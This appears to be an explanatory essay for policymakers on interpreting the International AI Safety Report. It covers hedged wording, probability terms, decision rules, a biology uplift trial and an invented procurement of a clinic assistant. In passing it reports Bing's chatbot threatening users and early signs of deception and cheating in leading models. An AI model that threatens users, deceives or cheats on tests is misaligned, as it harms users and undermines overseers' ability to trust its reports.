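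Experts may also disagree about what the evidence implies. "Economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts" on jobs, in part because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. A labour ministry planning a three-year retraining scheme doesn't need to settle what AI will eventually do. But it can't conclude that the chance of mass unemployment is fifty-fifty, or that either view is fringe, because the Report doesn't give the number of economists who hold each one. The same limits apply to the disagreement over loss of control, which some experts call implausible and others consider likely enough to deserve attention.

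Some hedges are about the future, as when the 2026 edition calls its four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030 "all plausible". An official can conclude that a plan which works in only one of the four is risky, but not that the four are equally likely, because the scenarios come without probabilities. Where the edition does give probabilities, forecasters' estimates can differ widely. In a pilot study, researchers asked how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a good record of prediction.

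The last cause of hedging is that somebody looked for a danger and could not exclude it. This hedge is probably the easiest to misread. In the Report's best-known example, developers released models with extra safeguards because they "could not rule out the possibility" that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

### What "could not rule out" means

The phrase means that a test did not show the model to be safe. An official cannot conclude from this that the model is dangerous, because the test may have been too small or too crude to show that any model is safe. A dangerous model would usually get the same result, so the official cannot conclude that the model is safe either.

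When a test fails to clear a model, how worried an official should be depends on how good the test is at clearing harmless models. In an invented example, 10% of new models have a dangerous capability. A good test clears 90% of the harmless models and 20% of the dangerous ones, so a model it fails to clear has a 47% chance of being dangerous. A poor test clears 10% of the harmless models and 2% of the dangerous ones, so a model it fails to clear has an 11% chance, barely above the 10% before testing. The developer could use the same words to report both results. The Report does not give the rate at which the companies' tests would clear harmless models, so an official can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

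The report's list of key developments raises the possibility that models could "meaningfully help" novices, while its executive summary raises the possibility that they could "assist" them. The summary's version is much less informative, because hardly anyone could rule out that a model which explains textbook biology would give a beginner some assistance. An official who quotes the finding should keep the word "meaningfully".

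A developer that has published no such statement may have a weaker model, or may never have checked. A ministry comparing suppliers shouldn't count the lack of a statement as evidence of safety.

### What "likely" means

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its writers a fixed scale of probability words. "Likely" means a probability of more than 66%, "very likely" more than 90% and "virtually certain" more than 99%. "Unlikely" means less than 33%, "very unlikely" less than 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" less than 1%. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%.

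The International AI Safety Report does not appear to have such a scale. The 2026 edition's pages on scope and methods don't define one, and its chapters on capabilities and risks use "likely" without a number. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that adoption rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely remain below 10%", and that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". The first is an estimate of something a survey could measure today and the second is a forecast with no date, but in both cases "likely" could mean 60% or 95%.

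A scale would help less than one might expect. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested how people read the IPCC's words for probability. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, aged 18 to 71, 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each one, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence.

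The volunteers were in four groups. One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's scale at any time by clicking a button. The other two saw a numerical range next to the word in each sentence, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one. The table compares the first two groups with the last two:

| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, words only in the sentence | Median estimate, words and numbers |
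|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Volunteers interpreted the extreme terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the IPCC's scale made little difference. Only 6% of the volunteers who could open it gave a range for "very likely" that lay wholly within the IPCC's, compared with 3% of those who couldn't. Putting numbers in the sentence itself worked better, and cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%.

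The experiment probably exaggerates the confusion over "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Budescu and colleagues had rewritten some of the sentences to include these terms, and three of the six contained a second negative, as in "very unlikely that" something "will not continue". The volunteers also weren't officials who read such reports as part of their job.

Later research found much the same problem outside the United States and in languages other than English. According to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), members of the public put "very likely" at 62% on average. Verma, Howgego and Padma report on an experiment across 24 countries and 17 languages, in which 27% of participants understood the IPCC's terms correctly from the words alone and 40% did when the numbers followed in brackets. At an IPCC (2016) meeting in Oslo, Budescu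 recommended that authors print a range beside each term and narrow it where the data allow, for example to "likely (65%–75%)".

Even a correctly read number may not be the one a ministry needs. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. He concludes that the IPCC's likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, on some scoring method. If he is right, an official could not simply put the IPCC's "likely", let alone the Report's, into a calculation of expected losses.

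An official who changes "likely" to "80%" in a briefing adds a number that isn't in the Report. The safest approach for a ministry is to quote the Report's words unchanged and give its own probability separately, with the name of the person who estimated it.

### When the evidence allows either decision

Suppose that, after reading everything available, officials can say only that the probability of a serious failure is between 0.1% and 5% a year. As in the earlier example, the system has a yearly benefit of 10 million and a possible loss of 500 million, so the ministry should deploy it if the probability is below 2%. On average, deploying would gain 9.5 million a year at 0.1% and lose 15 million a year at 5%, so officials cannot decide from the evidence alone.

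The IPCC's scale would not have helped here, because the whole range falls within "very unlikely". Even a reader who understood that term perfectly would not know whether to deploy the model.

The ministry needs a rule for acting under uncertainty, and sensible rules give different answers:

| Rule | Probability used | Average yearly result of full deployment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | 5% | Loss of 15 million | Refuse |
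| Expected value, every probability in the range equally likely | 2.55% | Loss of 2.75 million | Refuse |
| Expected value, every doubling equally likely | About 1.25% | Gain of about 3.7 million | Deploy |
| Staged trial | The whole range | Between a loss of 15 million and a gain of 9.5 million | Deploy on a small scale and measure |

Under the simplest form of a precautionary rule, officials plan for the worst probability the evidence allows. This protects them from disaster, but if the true figure is 0.1%, they give up 9.5 million a year. They would also refuse most new technology, because early evidence nearly always allows for a bad outcome.

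With an expected-value rule, officials use the average probability, which depends on how they spread their belief over the range. If they treat every value as equally likely, the average is 2.55% and they should refuse. If they are unsure even of the order of magnitude, they might give the step from 0.1% to 0.2% the same weight as the step from 2% to 4%. The average is then about 1.25%, and they should deploy. Nothing in the evidence favours either method, so an official who presents a single average should also show the decision that the other method gives.

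A staged trial can limit the damage while the ministry learns. If the ministry deploys the system in a tenth of its offices, and both the benefit and the possible loss shrink to a tenth, the worst average result is a loss of 1.5 million a year. The possible loss shrinks only if the trial is properly separated from the rest of the ministry, because a trial system with access to every taxpayer's file could leak all of them.

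A year without a serious failure proves little, so the trial also has to measure something that happens more often. Officials could plant dangerous errors in the system's output and record how many their staff catch, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

The range matters only because the threshold lies inside it. If the threshold were 10%, as it was for the earlier system without access to taxpayers' files, every probability in the range would favour deployment.

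### Does AI help novices in biology?

Developers could not rule out that AI helps novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence of real-world help as "mixed". They write that studies suggest AI can give substantially more assistance than the internet alone, "but larger studies are needed to confirm these results". They also mention one further study, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, whose results were not yet available.

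That was probably the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), since the Forum was one of its funders. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, fifteen days after the 2026 edition. The trial is the largest public randomised trial of its kind.

The team recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave each of them four hours of training in how to use AI. It then randomly assigned them to use either only the internet or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts on tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The people who judged the results did not know which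 group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

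So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By a standard approximation, a trial would need at least 500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

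Other results point to modest help. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did it about six days sooner. The team broke the last four of its five tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis that pooled all five tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

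The trial is good evidence against the strongest fears about the models of that summer. The models had their safety filters off, and they included Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, both of which their developers had released with extra safeguards. Another was o3, which had beaten most experts in the virology study. Yet very few novices succeeded, with or without AI, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Most earlier public studies had tested written plans and information searches. AI may well help beginners write a better plan without making them much better at carrying it out.

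The trial does not show that AI gives novices no help or that the developers were wrong to add safeguards. It leaves out some of the people and steps that a security ministry would worry about. Participants did not have to join the steps into one project, and they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which may be harder than the tasks themselves. People with training, or with much more practice at using AI, might benefit more. The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

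An official could use the trial to counter a claim that any student with a chatbot can now make a virus, but the trial would be weak evidence for relaxing controls on a model released in 2026. The Report's hedge was reasonable when it was published and remains so given the trial, although "substantially more" help now looks too strong a description for novices doing hands-on laboratory work.

### The dispute over the evidence dilemma

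The Report's "evidence dilemma" is part of a wider dispute about how much proof a government should demand before it acts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks altogether.

Casper and colleagues argue mainly that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms, such as subtle prejudice, are harder to measure than others. And an unprecedented accident leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

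They still do not recommend acting on every fear. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that thin evidence can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because rules such as registering models and reporting incidents produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 measures, and by their count in February 2025, Canada and the UK each had only one, a government institute for AI.

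The example with the 2% threshold supports this distinction by showing that a cheap precaution needs much weaker evidence than an expensive one. A range from 0.1% to 5% was too wide to settle whether the ministry should deploy. But suppose the ministry has deployed, and monitoring would cost 40,000 a year and prevent one in ten serious failures. The monitoring would then be worthwhile at any probability above 0.08%, which is below the whole range.

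Others worry that governments which act on speculative risks will misdirect their effort and lose real benefits. Casper and colleagues quote several people who hold this view. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to depart from existing rules only once they understand how much risk AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, and others opposed a Californian AI bill because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors take a milder position in an article on science- and evidence-based AI policy. They want a high standard of evidence for risks that would justify "highly committal policy", which leaves room for less committal measures.

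The biology trial gives this side some support. A panel of specialists and superforecasters expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and about 5% did. A government that had based its policy on that forecast would have overestimated the danger from novices. But the panel also overestimated the internet group, expecting 12% to succeed when about 7% did, so part of its mistake was underestimating how hard laboratory work is.

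The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their book *AI Snake Oil*. They argue that the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can) can't be meaningfully estimated, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. They have a point about false precision. But if a ministry with a 2% risk threshold deploys a system, it is acting as though the probability were below 2%, even if it declines to name a number.

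Casper and colleagues also question some of their opponents' motives. The evidence-based policy article has 17 authors, five of whom had ties to AI companies or other technology firms that the article did not disclose. A later note states only that several authors have unlisted affiliations. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

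Several of these critics helped to produce the Report, and none was attacking it. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor belong to the writing group of the 2026 edition, and Narayanan is one of its senior advisers. Some of the hedges may well be the wording that people with such different views could agree on.

Both sides' arguments do apply to the Report, however. If Casper and colleagues are right, its caution is itself a risk, because a company that opposes regulation can quote "remains uncertain" as a reason to do nothing. The Report's defenders could reply that it states the risks of waiting just as plainly. If the sceptics are right, the Report is too alarming, because covering fraud and loss of control in the same chapter may make a speculative risk look as well established as a common crime. The 2026 edition partly addresses this by calling loss-of-control scenarios "hypothesised".

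Bengio answers the charge of speculation by pointing to early signs of deception and cheating in some leading models. "We can't be in total denial about those risks", he told Transformer at the launch. The evidence comes mostly from laboratory tests. It is enough to justify looking for such behaviour when a model is in use, but it doesn't show how often a ministry would encounter it.

Much of the dispute is about how burdensome it would be to act early. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of process rules light, partly because leading developers have already promised to do some of what the rules would require. They also reject the objection that such rules are a slippery slope to heavier regulation, because people would still have to decide on each further step and would have better information by then. Their view of the burden is more convincing for a large developer that has to file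 a form than for a small ministry that has to read it. If nobody in the ministry has time to study the incident reports, the rules will produce paperwork without reducing the uncertainty.

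## How a ministry can use the Report in a decision

The Report is most useful early in a decision, when officials are working out what could go wrong and whom to ask. Its general findings can give them questions, a rough starting estimate and some conditions for a contract. The decision should rest mostly on evidence about the specific system being considered.

### From the Report to a list of questions

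An official can use the Report's table of contents as a checklist and mark each risk as relevant, irrelevant or another body's responsibility. For an AI assistant in a rural clinic, the official would set aside biological weapons but keep unreliable answers and over-reliance by staff. The section on reliability divides failures into invented facts, basic reasoning errors, failures on unusual inputs and mistakes in using tools. The official then has to add the subjects that the 2026 edition leaves out, above all privacy and bias.

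The checklist gives the ministry questions to ask the developer. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up and how it performed in internal tests, but that much of this never becomes public. A buyer has more leverage than a researcher because it can refuse to sign a contract until it has seen the answers, in confidence if necessary. A ministry that buys through a local reseller may find that the reseller doesn't know the answers either.

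Suppliers often answer such questions with a benchmark score. Leading models can pass medical exams, but in one study cited in the Report, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The exam questions may also have been in the training data, which most developers neither track nor disclose. Another study found that a model's accuracy when used alone does not reliably predict how well people do with its help. This is probably the most important objection for a ministry whose nurses will make the final decision.

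### An invented case: an assistant for clinic nurses

In this invented example, a health ministry runs 400 rural clinics, where nurses see most of the patients. The country has no institute that can test AI models. A supplier offers an AI assistant hosted on servers abroad. Nurses would use it on their phones to look up the national treatment guidelines, draft referral letters and calculate doses. They would write in the national language, which has millions of speakers but is rare online. The supplier expects 40,000 questions a month, and its brochure advertises a score of over 90% on a medical exam in English.

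The officials go through the 2026 edition and pick out six findings:

| Finding in the 2026 edition | Question it raises | Who can answer it | Condition it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions | How often does this assistant give dangerous advice on our clinics' questions? | Senior clinicians who mark its answers | No use with patients before a trial |
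| Models do worse in languages with little presence online | How much worse is it in our language than in English? | The ministry, by asking the same questions in both | Nurses get only the functions that pass in the national language |
| Users can sometimes get round safeguards by writing in a language that is uncommon in the training data | Do the filters work in our language? | The supplier, with testers who speak it | The supplier tests and repairs the filters before launch |
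| People correct AI less often when a correction takes extra effort | Will a nurse with a full waiting room notice a wrong answer? | Clinic managers, by planting errors | Every answer shows the guideline page it came from |
| Test results don't reliably predict performance in real use | What does the exam score tell us about our clinics? | Nobody, until the ministry has run a trial | The score does not count towards acceptance |
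| After several months with AI support, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it | Could the clinics cope if the service stopped? | The ministry's training staff | Nurses keep the printed guidelines and practise without the assistant |

These findings differ in how well they fit the case. The finding on languages fits best, because the ministry's language has little presence online. The finding on corrections comes from a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, but they were labelling data, and a nurse who fears for a patient may well make more effort. The tumour study is a reason to keep up the nurses' skills, but it followed specialists who read images, so its 6% figure is not a forecast for nurses.

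The officials can start from the 19% figure, though it is a poor estimate. It may be too high for a newer model and too low for one working in this language. Until a trial shows otherwise, they can reasonably assume that dangerous answers are common, which is enough reason to refuse the supplier's proposal to launch in all 400 clinics at once.

### Layers of protection

The Report also gives the officials an argument for using several safeguards instead of one. Bengio and colleagues compare this approach, called "defence-in-depth", to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection but which together prevent many. The Second Key Update reports that AI developers are adopting it too.

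A little arithmetic shows the attraction. Suppose that the model gives a dangerous answer to 2% of questions, that a filter catches 80% of those, and that nurses catch 70% of the ones that get past the filter. The share of answers that could then harm a patient is

2% × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.12%

But the ministry can't assume that the layers work equally well in its own clinics. If the filter catches only 30% of dangerous answers in the national language, and nurses who have come to trust the assistant catch only 20% of the rest, the share is

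2% × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.12%

This is more than nine times as high, although the safeguards on paper are the same. The ministry therefore has to measure each layer in the language and conditions in which it will operate. Bengio and colleagues add that defence-in-depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use. A filter does not stop nurses from slowly losing their skills, so the table also includes the printed guidelines and practice sessions.

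### Reading the system card and looking for other tests

The ministry can't use the Report for the rest of the decision, which depends on the particular product. The officials first ask the supplier which version of which model the assistant uses, then read the developer's system card for that version. In this case the card gives results for 14 languages, none of them the ministry's. It also describes the model with the developer's filters, whereas the supplier has written its own instructions and filters. The card is still worth an afternoon's reading, because it shows which dangers the developer considered and which languages it left out.

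They also read the developer's acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model. Bengio and colleagues note that developers commonly publish one with a new release. If the policy forbids medical advice without supervision by a clinician, the ministry needs to know before it trains 400 clinics to rely on the assistant. The contract should also say who pays if a wrong answer injures someone, because responsibility for AI is spread over developers, suppliers, buyers and users, and existing liability law may not settle who must pay.

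Next they look for a test by a foreign AI safety institute. They find one of the same model, but it covers hacking. They shouldn't read much into the lack of a medical test. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee UK AISI access to new models before release. An institute may have skipped a model because it lacked access or had more urgent work.

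A neighbouring country's health ministry may have better evidence than the best-equipped laboratory in London if its staff have tried a similar assistant in a language the two countries share. Officials can find out by phone whether it has.

### How little a small trial proves

The ministry then sets up a trial designed to avoid harming patients. Nurses in 20 clinics ask the assistant real questions but keep treating patients from the printed guidelines, and two senior clinicians mark every answer. The officials at first plan to stop after 100 questions.

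Let *p* be the true rate of serious errors. If the questions are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no serious error in *n* questions is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the officials set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. When *p* is small, the answer is very close to

*p* = 3/*n*

If an assistant gives 100 answers with no serious mistakes, the officials can say with 95% confidence only that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 3%. An assistant that gets 3% of answers seriously wrong would still have about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of giving 100 answers without a serious mistake. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of answers. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

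| Answers marked, none seriously wrong | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |

A trial of 100 answers is still a good way to catch a terrible system. If the assistant gave seriously wrong answers 19% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 100 answers would be below one in a billion. But a trial this small can hardly distinguish a decent system from a very good one.

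Before the trial starts, the ministry sets a limit of 1% for look-ups and letters, because the nurse can compare a look-up with the guideline page and a hospital doctor reads the letter. It sets a limit of 0.1% for doses, which a nurse may give within minutes. It then pays for 600 questions instead of 100.

The clinicians who mark the answers found no serious error in the 400 look-ups and letters, so the rate of serious errors is probably below 0.75%. They may have missed some, but even if they catch only 80% of serious errors, the limit rises only to about 0.9%, and the assistant still passes.

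The ministry was also somewhat lucky that its trial found no serious errors. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the ministry's limit, would still make at least one serious error in 400 answers about a third of the time. One error would have raised the highest plausible rate to about 1.2%, and the ministry would have rejected a good product. A larger trial makes it less likely that a good product is rejected.

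Three of the 200 dose calculations contain serious errors, which is 1.5%, and the true rate could be almost 4%. Even 200 calculations with no serious errors would not have been enough, because they would only show that the rate is below 1.5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free calculations, more than two clinicians can mark. The ministry has the supplier switch off dose calculation and gives the nurses an ordinary calculator program, which always returns the same dose for the same weight.

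The officials should also be cautious about the result for look-ups. The formula assumes independent questions, but nurses in 20 clinics tend to ask about the same few illnesses. If malaria accounts for half of the questions, the trial is much weaker evidence about snake bites. Because nurses had orders not to rely on the assistant during the trial, it also can't show whether they trust the assistant too much.

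### Stop conditions and a date for review

The ministry approves look-ups and letters in the same 20 clinics for six months. Managers occasionally plant a wrong answer and record whether the nurse notices, which some researchers call a "reliance drill". The drills start in the first week because Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later.

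The ministry writes down in advance what would make it suspend the service. It will do so if investigators trace any injury to the assistant, if the model is changed without notice, or if clinicians, who mark 300 answers a month, find two serious errors in a month. If the true rate of serious errors rose to 1%, the two-error rule would catch it in any given month about 80% of the time.

Such a rule would sometimes suspend a good service. Even at a true error rate of 0.1%, two errors would occur in the same month about once every 27 months. The ministry can accept this because the printed guidelines are still available. A hospital that could no longer function without its assistant would be tempted to explain the errors away, so it should choose a fallback before it sets a rule. One named official has the authority to switch the service off without asking the minister.

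The approval lapses after six months unless somebody signs a new one, because a busy ministry will let a service keep running if nobody has to act. The review happens earlier if the model is updated, since the 400 clean answers came from the old version. The officials also search for incidents since the Report's evidence cut-off, and go through the table again when a new edition appears.

### Explaining the decision to parliament and other governments

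A minister who approves such an assistant will have to defend it to people who mean different things by "safe". In *AI safety*, a briefing for members of the UK Parliament, Rough (2026) calls AI safety an emerging concept and notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. In a debate on the clinics, one member might be thinking of wrong doses and another of human extinction. The Report uses separate terms for these concerns, "reliability challenges" and "loss of control", and covers each in a few pages that both members can read.

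The Report's vocabulary also helps ministers answer questions precisely. On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask how confident the government was that developers' pre-deployment safety evaluations were robust enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Her letter was about the Hugging Face incident and did not mention the Report, but a minister in any country could use the evaluation gap to explain why even a well-run evaluation justifies only limited confidence.

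Some of the Report's terms have different meanings in other documents. In the 2026 edition, "systemic risks" are those that result from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, such as effects on jobs. Bengio and colleagues warn in a footnote that the EU AI Act uses the same term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI. Two officials, one using the Report and the other the Act, could therefore agree to monitor systemic risks but monitor different things.

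People who share a vocabulary can also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, and the first is missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The invented ministry had to choose its own figures of 1% and 0.1% because no edition of the Report could have set them.

### Publicity and use in decisions

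Governments can promote the Report without using it. A reasonable test of use is whether a finding changed what a ministry asked, bought, restricted or refused. The invented ministry passes this test because, if its officials had read only the brochure, they probably would not have planted errors or checked the filters in the national language.

Australia's official page on the 2026 edition is useful publicity. It concludes that uncertainty about AI's future makes it more important for developers, researchers and policymakers to manage risks. That conclusion is about AI in general and doesn't settle any question about a particular model.

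In Kenya, Daystar University hosted a launch of the 2026 edition in September 2026, seven months after publication. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, ran a long summary that covered fake images, cyberattacks, jobs and loneliness but mentioned no decision by the Kenyan government. The launch may still have done some good, because a health official in Nairobi who read the article would have learned that people correct AI less often when doing so takes effort, which is relevant to a clinic.

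The UK government supports the Report but also has its own testers at UK AISI. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Narayan calls the Report "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders". When he reported to Parliament on AI capabilities that September, in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), he relied on UK AISI's newer tests of how fast AI's cyber skills are improving. A minister without such an institute needs the Report more and has to accept older figures.

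Citing the Report in a national strategy or in guidance for officials would be more than publicity but less than using it in a decision. For example, a strategy could use the finding on languages to require every ministry to test AI in the languages its citizens speak. This could improve dozens of purchases without deciding any of them. Such influence is hard to trace because the officials who run the tests may never have heard of the Report.

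### How officials can misuse the Report

The most tempting misuse of the Report is to cite it as clearance for a model. In the invented case, the supplier might point out that the 2026 edition lists the supplier's model among leading examples and describes no accident involving it. Neither fact is evidence of safety, because the Report's writers ran no tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that even when red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, finds no risks, this does not mean that the risks are low. The warning applies even more strongly when no one has tested the model.

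The opposite misuse is to cite the Report as grounds for banning one model. An opposition politician could quote the 19% figure and demand that the ministry drop the assistant. But the figure comes from other models, so it supports a rule on all medical chatbots at least as strongly. To argue against this assistant in particular, the politician would need evidence about it, such as the three wrong doses, and about how often nurses make the same mistakes without it.

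Some readers also turn descriptions into recommendations. IISD, a Canadian research institute on sustainable development, titled its article *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* and wrote that the Report recommends layering several approaches. The Standard similarly writes that the Report "proposes" safeguards against cyberattacks. The mistake is understandable, since a heading in the executive summary says, in effect, that layers make risk management more robust. But an official who repeats it presents the ministry's own choice as the advice of experts from 30 countries, and makes it harder for parliament to hold the ministry responsible.

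News summaries can also misstate what the Report covers. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) lists AI's impact on the environment among the threats covered, although the 2026 edition dropped that subject. The same article quotes one of the edition's most useful warnings, that the gaps in knowledge "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim".

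An official can avoid most of these mistakes by keeping the Report's evidence and the ministry's own in separate sentences. In the invented case, the file might read: "The 2026 edition, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found that AI models do worse in languages with little presence online. In our trial of this version, we found no serious errors in 400 look-ups and letters in the national language, and three in 200 dose calculations. We have therefore approved the assistant for look-ups and letters only, in 20 clinics, for six months."

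## Whether an international body could give faster or model-specific findings

The invented ministry had to test its clinic assistant itself because no international body had done so. For medicines, the World Health Organization (WHO) examines named products and publishes a list of those that meet its standards, and countries with weak regulators rely on that list. No international body does the same for AI models, but the Report and a United Nations panel both review AI research, and a network of AI safety institutes sometimes tests models together.

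| | What goes in | Who judges | What comes out | How fast | Who may rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Report | Published research | Independent writers under a Chair | Findings about AI in general | Yearly | Any government, for background |
| UN scientific panel | Published research | 40 experts | Findings about AI in general | Yearly, with briefs in between | Any government, for background |
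| WHO prequalification | A manufacturer's data and WHO's own inspections | WHO's assessors and inspectors | A list of named products | Months to years per product | UN buyers and national regulators |
| Joint tests by safety institutes | New tests of a few models | The institutes' staff | Lessons about test methods, with some results | Irregularly | Mainly other testers |

### The UN's scientific panel

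The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the UN Panel") in 2025. Its members come from all five UN regions, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Members serve in a personal capacity. Their terms run from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's Washington office.

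The UN Panel must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It may also write thematic briefs and update the General Assembly up to twice a year, according to the United Nations. Global Issues' *Putting humans at the centre* (2026) calls it "not a regulatory body". It will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, so a ministry has no reason to wait for its approval.

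The UN Panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) came out on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It covers more subjects than the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, including privacy, bias and the environment. For the clinics in the earlier example, the most useful page may be the one on Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into Tigrinya has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis. The UN Panel concludes that AI is not ready for high-stakes use unless somebody has adapted, constrained and tested it for the language and culture concerned.

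The preliminary report contains little about particular models. One passage describes an AI assistant in a national health app that judges patients' first needs with 93% accuracy, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product, but it names neither product. A box on cyberattacks names Anthropic's Mythos model and describes old software flaws that advanced models have found. The box draws largely on accounts by Anthropic and by the engineers of the Firefox browser, and contains no advice on whether a government should use the model. According to a disclaimer at the front of the report, a mention of a company's product does not imply UN endorsement.

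The UN Panel also argues that evaluators must test the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, not just the model. By that standard, an international finding about the model would not have covered the supplier's filters or the nurses.

The UN Panel is not much faster than the Report either. The Panel's main chart of test scores ends in April 2026, so the newest scores were about two months old at publication. The next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The April 2026 scores will be about 13 months old by then.

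The UN Panel's thematic briefs could fill the gap. By November 2026 it had published one on testing models in countries' own languages, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

### How far the two syntheses are independent

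The UN Panel's report is not a fully independent check on the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs one team and co-chairs the other, and the UN Panel cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report in at least seven places, including for the evidence dilemma. That edition also appears twice in the UN Panel's reference list, under different numbers. An official who found the same claim in both reports could easily count the same evidence twice.

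If two equally precise estimates have errors with correlation *ρ*, together they are worth

2/(1 + *ρ*)

independent estimates. With no correlation they are worth two. If shared authors and sources pushed the correlation up to 0.8, they would be worth only 1.1. Nobody has measured the correlation between these two syntheses, but on subjects where one cites the other it must be high.

When the UN Panel repeats a finding from the Report, officials learn that experts from rival countries can accept it, which is useful to a ministry that has to defend the finding at home. The Panel's members include two Americans, two Chinese scientists and a Russian, and they describe their text as a "broad consensus". Bengio has the final say on the Report, but on the Panel he has to persuade a co-chair and 38 other colleagues.

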